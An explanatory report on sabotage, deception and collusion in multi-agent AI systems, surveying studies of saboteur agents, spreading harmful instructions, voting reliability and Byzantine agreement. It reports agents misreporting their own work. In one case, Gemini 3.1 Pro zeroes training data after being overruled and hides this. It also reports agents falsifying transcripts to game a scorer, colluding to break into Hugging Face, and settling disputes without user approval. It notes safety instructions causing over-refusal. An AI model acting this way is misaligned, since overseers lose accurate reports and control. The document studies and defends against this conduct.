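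Each underlying score is based on only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Invented facts did the most damage among peers, whose accuracy on programming tasks fell from 84% to 55%. Dragging out the discussion hardly affected the answers but used more tokens. On one set of general-knowledge questions, peers used about 10,900 per task instead of 6,500.

In tests by Xie and colleagues on school mathematics problems, a saboteur that shifted the question reduced a layered team's accuracy from 94% to 69%, while a team with a coordinator fell only from 93% to 87%. These results are less favourable to layered teams than the researchers' description of them as considerably robust. On average, teams with a coordinator lost the least accuracy, although they were also the least accurate without a saboteur. The researchers warn that such a team may become highly vulnerable if the saboteur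 is the coordinator.

Larger teams of peers did worse. With a saboteur that shifted the question, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. Additional honest members would dilute a lone saboteur's influence in a simple vote, but in an open discussion they can also adopt its version of the question and repeat it. Some of the decline might have occurred without a saboteur, however, since six copies of a weak model may hinder each other.

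### Detecting a hidden saboteur from its messages

The same researchers built a detection method called AgentXposed. It scores an agent from 1 to 10 on six human personality traits, including honesty and conscientiousness, based on the agent's early messages, and updates the scores as the agent works. If the scores drift too far from their initial values, it questions the agent more and more pointedly, using a technique from police interrogation, and decides from the change in scores whether the agent is a saboteur.

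Of the disguised saboteurs, the method was best at detecting agents that kept arguing for a worse answer and worst at detecting those that dragged out the discussion. Among peers, it caught 56% of the delaying agents, and 76% of the agents it flagged were saboteurs. A score out of 100 combining these two measures ranged from 65 to 81 for disguised saboteurs and was about 89 or higher for agents that openly stated false facts or had an obviously malicious personality.

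These figures would probably be worse in practice. The main tests used conversations with a saboteur, but most real teams have none. If the method wrongly flags even a small share of honest agents, most of its alarms in a large deployment will be false. It also looks for a change in behaviour, so it might miss an agent that was deceptive from its first message.

After detecting the saboteur, Xie and colleagues either removed it or reminded it of its proper role. Removal restored around 10 points of accuracy in several settings but lowered accuracy on programming tasks, perhaps because the team had one fewer agent. Reminders raised accuracy on those tasks by 2 to 4 points, but they can only work on an agent that still responds to guidance.

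### The saboteur's position in the team

In the tests so far, the agents mostly exchanged messages. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes an experiment in which six agents could share files while carrying out a scientific study. Their model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, refused direct orders to falsify the results, so the experimenter gave one agent a private briefing that presented several distortions as strict scientific standards. The agent followed it in all six sabotage runs. It may have believed it was protecting the study, so whether this counts as sabotage depends on whether it understood the damage.

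The damage depended on the sabotaging agent's role. When it produced the raw data, the other agents noticed that the data didn't match their expectations. In one run they refused to use the data and handed in an incomplete study. When it analysed the data, it openly documented its changes, and the auditor approved them because they were consistent and on record. When it was the auditor, it changed the other agents' code at least six times, and the final data were its corrupted version.

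Distortions that an agent openly defended got past the auditor more easily than unexplained ones. In these runs, the auditor mostly checked whether an agent had documented its method, and less often whether the method made sense. The experimenter acknowledges that the auditor's instructions may explain this. The experiment used one small model and eleven runs, five of them without sabotage, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

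### Harmful instructions that spread

An instruction can do more damage than a false report if each agent that obeys it also passes it on. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. Once normal work had begun, they sent one agent an instruction meant to make the group destroy equipment. Agents often reworded the message before passing it on, so a filter searching for the original text would miss many copies.

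The researchers compared two kinds of defence. One was a general safety instruction to watch for suspicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having received a different malicious request and handled it safely. Each came in a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active one, in which it also warns its colleagues. The researchers also checked whether agents would still carry out requests that were unusual but harmless. These are the averages over five OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024:

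| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" in the paper's title is a loss of cooperation, which only the instructions caused here. With one version of GPT-4o, the active instruction cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 17%. An example of an attack probably gives an agent a clearer idea of what to refuse than a general warning, which can make anything unusual look suspicious. The differences in safety between the defences are small compared with the margins of error, so the vaccines' main advantage is preserving cooperation.

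Neither kind of defence worked for every model. GPT-3.5 became less safe when given the instructions, and the passive vaccine didn't help GPT-4o mini. Peigné and colleagues also used only six harmless requests to measure cooperation, and agents that accept odd requests don't necessarily work well together.

### Do newer models still obey their peers?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reported that all 18 models tested carried out harmful requests from a peer agent, even when a model had refused the same request when it came by other routes. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

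In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. They gave one agent in a team of six coding agents such an idea and the aim of spreading it. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but did not take hold among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily.

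Some converted agents then discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues that hadn't joined them. Some of these conversations were between agents that had started out with ordinary instructions. This shows how a spreading instruction can turn loyal agents into saboteurs, though seriously harmful actions were rare.

A model that resists in one setting may give in elsewhere. In a second experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and kept only their files between meetings. This time the researchers tried to spread instructions for specific actions, some of them destructive. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, while Sonnet 4.6 refused completely and warned the other agent. Models no longer all obey their peers, but a model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it will resist.

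Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection, even against messages the researchers developed specifically to overcome it. Warned agents also often persuaded the others to delete the harmful instructions. Given the earlier results from the simulated laboratory, a company that adds such a warning should also check that its agents still accept unusual but legitimate requests.

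Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. Their messages failed to spread on a simulated social network, except for a version that relied partly on conventional malware, and they found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when a company's agents deal with those of other firms, malicious instructions can arrive by a route the company can neither see nor control.

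### When checking is worth the cost

If trusting everyone and suspecting everyone both fail, agents have to decide whom to check and when. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this with a survival game. Four agents each know one part of a password, and the group escapes if any of them enters the whole password correctly. An agent can spend a coin to check another's part. An agent that enters a wrong password dies, but if nobody tries, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents use the model under test and the fourth follows a script. Chen counts a model as trusting if it checks less than the same model with no memory of earlier games.

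With a reliable partner, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times per game, and nearly all its deaths came from indecision, so constant checking did harm even when it prevented mistakes.

When the partner failed after several good games, the models that had come to trust it started checking more again. After an early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused on the partner that had failed, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rechecked the whole team. Rechecking everyone would let a saboteur make other agents waste effort on honest colleagues. Two failures in a row caused longer-lasting suspicion than two far apart, so an agent that deceives only occasionally might keep much of its credibility.

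Some research has found models worse at using a colleague's record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that they relied on superficial cues in the current conversation and followed their peers even when this contradicted what they knew. The models in Chen's game had little other information, which may have made the record harder to ignore.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculated exactly when checking a partner's work is worthwhile. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, and Sonnet 5 in 62.3%. Sonnet 5 ran a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing had too little benefit to justify it. Across all seven models, more than half of such unjustified tests could not have improved any later decision.

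In 15 other scenarios, a model could learn about its partners by dividing the work so that each partner's contribution was visible. This cost slightly more at first but led to better results later. Sonnet 5 chose it only once, although it readily bought explicit tests that gave similar information. How often an agent checks its partners is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges them.

Telling models exactly how likely each partner was to be reliable didn't solve the problem either. With this information, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Reputation scores for agents might therefore help less than expected. In both studies, the partners failed according to fixed rules, whereas a deceptive agent can choose when to fail, for instance by working reliably until the other agents stop checking its work.

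## What sabotage does to the reliability of the whole system

An agent that lies, stalls or deletes files may ruin the final result or hardly affect it, depending on how the other agents use its work. If each agent builds on the previous agent's output, a single bad stage can spoil the final result. If several agents do the same task separately and the system takes the majority answer, the result can still be right when some of them are wrong. Real deployments usually combine the two arrangements.

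### Sabotage in a chain

If the stages fail independently and no later stage repairs an earlier mistake, a chain's reliability is the product of the success rates of its stages:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A chain of five stages that each succeed 98% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If sabotage cuts one stage's success rate to 50%, the chain succeeds about 46% of the time (0.98⁴ × 0.5), even though the agents at the other four stages work as well as before.

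Making the honest agents more reliable can't make up for this, because even if the other four never failed, the chain would succeed only 50% of the time. Checking the sabotaged stage helps more. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of that stage's bad outputs and an honest agent redoes them with the usual 98% success rate. The stage then succeeds 94% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 87% of the time. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad outputs, the chain succeeds 69% of the time. The 87% and 69% figures assume that the reviewer never rejects good work and that the saboteur doesn't learn what the reviewer looks for.

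### Sabotage in a vote

Now suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The group is right if at least three of them are. Adding up the chances that exactly three, four or five are right gives

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If one member always votes for the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right, and the group's accuracy drops to 94.8%. With two such members, all three honest agents must be right, which happens 72.9% of the time, so a company would do better with one honest agent than with the group of five.

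Shutting down a voting agent does less harm than corrupting one. If a saboteur shuts down one of the five agents, the remaining four are right 94.8% of the time, tie 4.9% of the time, and give a wrong answer 0.4% of the time. A tie at least alerts people to a problem. If the saboteur shuts down two, the majority of the remaining three is still right 97.2% of the time. In a chain, shutting down one agent stops the whole job, but nobody receives a wrong result.

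Reliability also depends on who counts the votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers whose votes go either straight to a supervisor or to three team leads, who each pass on the majority view of three workers. If every worker errs 10% of the time, the supervisor gets the wrong answer in 0.09% of cases without the leads and 0.23% with them. Controlling the direct vote takes five corrupt workers. With leads, it takes either four corrupt workers, two in each of two teams, or two corrupt leads.

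### Errors that copies of one model share

These figures for votes assume that the agents err independently. Correlated failure, in which the same fault appears in many agents at once, breaks that assumption. Suppose something such as an ambiguous instruction misleads all the honest agents together 5% of the time, and they otherwise err independently as before. The group of five is then right 0.95 × 0.991 of the time, or 94.2%. More voters would hardly help, because no group can be right more than 95% of the time.

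| Who votes | Independent errors | With 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| One honest agent | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| Five honest agents | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| Four honest, one always wrong | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Three honest, two always wrong | 72.9% | 69.3% |

In this example, a small rate of shared failure reduces an honest group's reliability slightly more than one saboteur does. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the general rule that as more agents vote, the vote's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

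Copies of one model make very similar choices. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their work the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

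The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. These failures are stronger evidence of shared errors than similar choices alone, such as a harmless shared title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other) but both lose if both defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in practice, since agents will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

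*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured shared errors by having 15 models make rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers may inflate these correlations.

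A variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) can be used to convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent agents. N agents with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. By this measure, five copies of one model are equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3 independent agents, and five different models to 1.5 to 2.0.

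Mixing models helps, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 of them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

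*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate, so better models may give a group less protection than their individual scores suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, and recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes.

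Shared weaknesses also make sabotage easier. A planted instruction that hijacks one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so a company that planned for one corrupt voter in five may find that all five are corrupt. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse".

### Agreement when some members are traitors

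When agents exchange private messages instead of casting votes that everyone can see, a saboteur can tell one colleague that a test passed and another that it failed. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when the loyal members of such a group can still agree. They imagined generals who must decide by messenger whether to attack a city, while some of them are traitors who may do anything. If the messages are unsigned, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes four members and tolerating two takes seven, so a group of five can tolerate only one.

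Three generals can't reliably coordinate if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

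A third lieutenant solves the problem, since the lieutenants can then compare the orders they received and follow the majority. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because they let a lieutenant prove what the commander ordered. For software agents, a message board that everyone reads and nobody can edit would have much the same effect.

The theorem guarantees less for copies of a language model than it seems to. It assumes that every receiver knows who sent a message, but agents in Anthropic's migration experiment disguised malicious code as a rival's. It also assumes a limit on the number of traitors. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of traitors can grow while the system runs, as harmful instructions spread from agent to agent. If the agents are copies of one model, they can all become traitors at once.

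Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the agents are right. Lamport and his co-authors note that their method ensures only that all members use the same input, even if a faulty source made that input meaningless. Five copies of a model that share a misconception can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still agree on a mistake.

Finally, the theorem assumes that loyal members follow the prescribed procedure exactly, and language models often don't. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer any number, and none were traitors. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. The stronger of the two small Qwen3 models tested succeeded 75.4% of the time, but only 59.1% when the instructions said traitors might be present.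 When the researchers added real traitors, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom adopted a false number.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a simple remedy for sabotage in a similar game. A group of 15 honest agents and two traitors was far larger than the theorem requires, yet the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten runs, depending on the settings. When a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs at each setting tested with two traitors.

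The traitors in this game proposed numbers towards the ends of the range, which the filter removes. A traitor that proposed plausible numbers could evade it. The method also needs proposals that a program can put in order, and there is no obvious way to rank pieces of code from lowest to highest.

When answers are in words, agents need another way to decide whom to ignore. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes weighting each agent's answer by its confidence, and reports good results even when 85.7% of the agents are faulty, far above the classical limit of one third. However, the method depends on honest confidence scores. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 common-sense questions with four strong agents, two weaker ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. In a group where all the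 agents could talk to each other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. When each agent instead scored the others' answers itself and discarded the worst, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%.

### Which teams suffer most from a faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of team structures. The researchers put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams (whose members talk back and forth as equals) and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the senior agent always seeing several versions of the answer from agents doing the same sub-task. If they are right, a senior agent that sees only one summary wouldn't provide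 this protection.

One faulty agent cut performance by 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation, where a small error rarely makes the whole text useless. Faulty agents that handed out tasks did more damage than those that carried them out. In one system, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. This supports Xie and colleagues' warning about saboteurs acting as coordinators.

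Newer work suggests that what each agent knows is at least as important as how the team is organised. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) rewrote the messages on one communication channel at a time in teams of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). In a customer-service task where each agent had different records, corrupting one channel turned a correct decision into a wrong one about 35% of the time in a chain, compared with 10% in a mesh, where every agent talks to every other. When agents debated a question that all of them could read, the rate was at most about 7%. Agents can check a colleague's answer against a question they have read, but they have to trust a colleague's report of customer records they haven't seen.

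Vulnerability also varies widely between channels within a team, which these averages don't show. In customer service, the most vulnerable fifth of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

More connections also give an error more ways to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors eventually reached nearly the whole team in both centralised and mesh structures, but more slowly in the mesh. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a mesh exposes more agents to a false claim but also gives each agent more sources to check it against.

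### Separating sabotage from poor coordination

A team that fails with a saboteur might have failed without one. To measure the damage from sabotage, researchers need to compare runs that differ only in whether a saboteur is present.

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with agents that arrange a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. In one version, Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor and GPT-5.4 for five assistants. All the agents were honest, but they failed to book the meeting in all ten runs. The professor's agent handled each conversation separately and couldn't combine the replies. When it could see all its conversations together, the agents booked the meeting in nine of ten runs. The researchers then replaced one assistant's agent with one that kept making excuses, and the agents booked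 the meeting in only four of ten runs.

Here, poor coordination alone did more damage than the saboteur, and fixing it didn't make the team resistant to sabotage. In many of the failed runs, the professor's agent was waiting for the professor to decide whether to go ahead without the missing assistant, and waiting may be the right thing to do. When GPT-5.4 acted for everyone, the agents succeeded in five of ten runs both with and without the saboteur. Because there were so few runs and the definitions of success differed slightly, only the large differences are informative.

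Anthropic's game-building groups coordinated poorly, but Anthropic reports no sabotage in them. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that got merged fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Poor coordination is enough to explain the hundreds of abandoned changes, but someone who saw only those changes might suspect sabotage.

The merge rate is also a poor measure of whether the system produced good work. Groups with high merge rates still produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. A saboteur that quietly merged harmful changes might even raise the merge rate.

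Dividing a task among agents can reduce reliability even without sabotage. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. All had the same token budget, and no team included a saboteur. On average, the teams did about as well as a single agent. They did up to 81% better at financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, but 39% to 70% worse at a planning game in which each step depends on the last. A company that compares a sabotaged team only with a perfect one would blame the saboteur for losses caused by dividing the task.

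### When redundancy and review repair the damage

Redundancy works when agents fail on different cases and enough of them keep running. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three models looked up hazard codes for chemical substances and then voted. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single model. The models failed on different substances, but this could be luck, since there were only seven. The remaining failure occurred when a server error removed one model from the vote and another model left out a code. A saboteur could create the same situation on purpose by shutting down one model.

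Review can repair most of the damage if the reviewer examines the work itself. Huang and colleagues tested a team of programming agents that worked in a linear sequence, and a faulty agent cut the team's accuracy from 76% to 43%. Accuracy returned to 75% when the researchers told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that corrected their messages. But all six systems in the study could overlook a bug if a comment in the code claimed that someone had already fixed it. Although the models were old, the newer auditor described in the previous section made a similar mistake when it approved distorted data because the saboteur had documented its changes.

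A central reviewer also catches ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues found logical contradictions in 9.1% of cases when an orchestrator checked the subagents' work, and in 16.8% when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results. They also estimate that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in the separate teams and 4.4-fold in the centralised ones. But this error multiplication didn't predict a team's success once they accounted for other differences, so it is weak evidence of how many task failures a central check would prevent.

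Companies that can't check every channel between agents can choose which ones to check. Li and colleagues ranked channels by their position in the team and by how much the team's results worsened when they removed a channel or blanked out its messages. They then had a detector watch a fifth of the channels and compare each message with the receiver's other evidence. It prevented 32% of attacks on the highest-ranked channels and 14% on randomly chosen ones. An attacker who can work out the ranking also learns which channels are most worth corrupting.

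Adding voters and reviewers doesn't help if they all rely on something the saboteur has changed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that a group of any size still judges work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If a saboteur alters the specification, honest reviewers will unanimously approve the wrong program. When computers depend on a single faulty sensor, Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sensors. The equivalent for AI agents is to have a second agent read the original document instead of relying on the first agent's summary.

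## How interference between agents hides failures from human overseers

People rarely watch agents work, so they learn what happened from the finished product, the agent's report and, if something seems wrong, the logs. Interference can corrupt all of these. A person may then blame the wrong cause, accept a false report, miss a decision that the agents made among themselves, or investigate with damaged records. In several of the cases below, the agents were trying to deceive a rival or a scoring program, and any effect on people was unintended.

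### Damage that looks like a bug or another agent's work

If a rival keeps killing an agent's program, the agent's user sees an unreliable service and will probably look for a bug, since software stops for many ordinary reasons. Debugging won't help, because nothing is wrong with the program. The user may also conclude that the agent writes poor code and replace it.

The disguises in the migration experiment would make the real cause of a failure harder to find. The agents meant them for their rivals, but a person reading the list of running programs sees the same names. An engineer might mistake a kill script for a routine health monitor, or blame an attack on the wrong agent. Shutting down that agent would leave the saboteur running. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone trying to diagnose these fights from outside, so it is unclear how often the disguises would fool an engineer.

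*Agents of Chaos* describes how an owner misdiagnosed an exchange between two agents. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. A user kept two of the agents talking by prompting them every few messages. To their owner, they seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and the owner panicked and shut one of them down.

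Agents make similar mistakes about who did what. In a later test, one agent mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Another agent correctly identified the mistake but didn't intervene. If an overseer asks an agent who caused a problem, the agent may therefore give a confident but wrong answer.

Names in a log can also mislead overseers. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel with the agent. The agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access. Anyone who later read that channel would think the owner had ordered the deletion, unless they checked the account's permanent ID. Another agent with a chat account could impersonate an owner in the same way.

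*Agents of Chaos* also warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. If a hijacked agent gives false figures to a second agent, which then sends a customer the wrong invoice, only the second agent's name appears on the invoice.

### Reports of success that are not true

The clearest false report in that study came from an agent called Ash. A researcher gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it wiped the mail software on its own machine and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, while Ash had lost its access to email.

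Ash made other false or incomplete reports. It told a researcher that it had deleted all record of some people's names, although the conversation it was working from still contained them. It announced more than a dozen times that it had stopped responding, then replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. When a researcher asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs and reported that the set-up was complete. That was accurate, but it left out what the owner most needed to know, which was that the programs would run forever.

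Promises between agents can be just as unreliable. Two agents, Doug and Mira, discussed a researcher who kept asking them to move files, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting entry about this in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept to it. An owner who read the conversation would think the agents had adopted a safer policy.

These agents mostly misreported their own work, and no other agent was sabotaging them. *Agents of Chaos* warns that such reports create a "false record of system state" on which people and other agents later rely. When several agents share an environment, even an honest report can later become false. An agent in the migration experiment could truthfully report that its version was running, and a rival could replace that version minutes later, so all three users could receive reports that were true when written.

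Automatic status checks have the same weakness. If an agent passes off its Rust program as TypeScript to fool a rival's watchdog, a dashboard that relies on the same check will also show people the wrong version.

A report can also mislead by omission. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated AI company in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment meant to remove certain concepts from a model during training. After its managers overruled it, Gemini replaced the data that specified the concepts with zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing. Its summary reported a successful run without operational errors and didn't mention the replacement. Gemini admitted the replacement only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes.

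Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while 11 other models acted covertly in only one of 220. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so the comparison overstates how unusual this model is. The sabotage targeted the research team rather than another agent, but an agent could hide sabotage of another agent by the same kind of omission. Precise questions don't always get truthful answers either. In a variant of the scenario, Gemini invented the measurements that the team expected and edited other records to match. The project lead discovered this by comparing the model files byte by byte.

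People may trust a report more when a second agent confirms it. Two AI agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the email as a trick, which a researcher had sent as a test. But they checked the claim by asking the chat account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. They then treated each other's agreement as further support. An overseer would see two confirmations, both based on the same unreliable source.

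### Settlements that the users never approved

Agents can also end a conflict in a way that leaves no visible problem. For example, some Mythos 5 agents held performance tournaments to end the migration fight. The Rust agent that hoped for a favourable measure called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" in its reasoning.

An overseer would see a stable backend written in the language that did best in a test. But two of the three users didn't get the migration they had asked for, and the agents had made a decision that the company should have made.

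At least two migrations had to fail anyway, and the tournament's performance test was a better way to choose a language than favoring whichever agent locked the others out first. But the company may care about something else more than performance. It might prefer TypeScript because its staff know the language, even if Rust is faster. The agents had no authority to make this choice for their users. A blog post on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, argues that the agents had taken over the users' right to judge whether the job was done.

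This harm stays hidden only if nobody tells the users. After many of the truces, agents asked for a person to step in, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they also did after a tournament.

Agents may coordinate without exchanging messages. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. This is collusion rather than sabotage, but it means an overseer could read every message the agents sent and still miss that they were coordinating.

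### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated for days without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, and reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but the three write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

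The incident was mainly collusion rather than sabotage between agents, but it is relevant here because agents pressed others to wreck their own runs, clashed with each other, and left records that could mislead an investigator.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same package store. On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages there as folder names.

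Roughly 1,200 agents joined this message board by 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that OpenAI's scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had seen its flag too early. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the calculated flags.

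This mistake helped persuade some agents to give up their own runs. The group wanted to test ideas that could crash an agent or make its task impossible, so some agents recruited others as test subjects, mostly those with little of their budget left. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, another told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag, and that the results would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. Agents also persuaded one with a very large remaining budget to "sacrifice" its run.

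It is debatable whether this was sabotage. The recruiters foresaw that the test subjects would probably fail their tasks, but the subjects agreed and ran the experiments on themselves. Some agreed because they believed their tasks were already lost, and the recruiters seem to have believed this too.

Someone who saw only the benchmark results couldn't tell an agent that wrecked its run for the group from one that had crashed or failed a difficult task. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent noticed that the volunteers for a risky experiment had gone silent and warned the rest to stop. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to confirm that the experiment had caused the crashes.

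The agents also interfered with each other. They had developed rules for shared resources, such as posting "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, but not all of them followed these rules. One agent found that somebody had overwritten files despite its HOLD, and it couldn't tell whether this was careless or malicious. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them answered.

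Any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July. But one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If the agents could not be sure who had written a message, an outside investigator could easily blame the wrong agent.

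### Records that could mislead an investigator

Because the agents expected a program to read their transcripts, many of them wanted to alter what it would see. Some managed to make a transcript show something that hadn't happened. Wijk and colleagues found false entries of this kind in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. When the agents wrote about altering transcripts, they discussed the scoring program, not people, and the investigators found no case of an agent successfully changing earlier entries. They therefore had no evidence that false entries had distorted the overall account. But a technique that deceives a program can also deceive a person who reads the same transcript.

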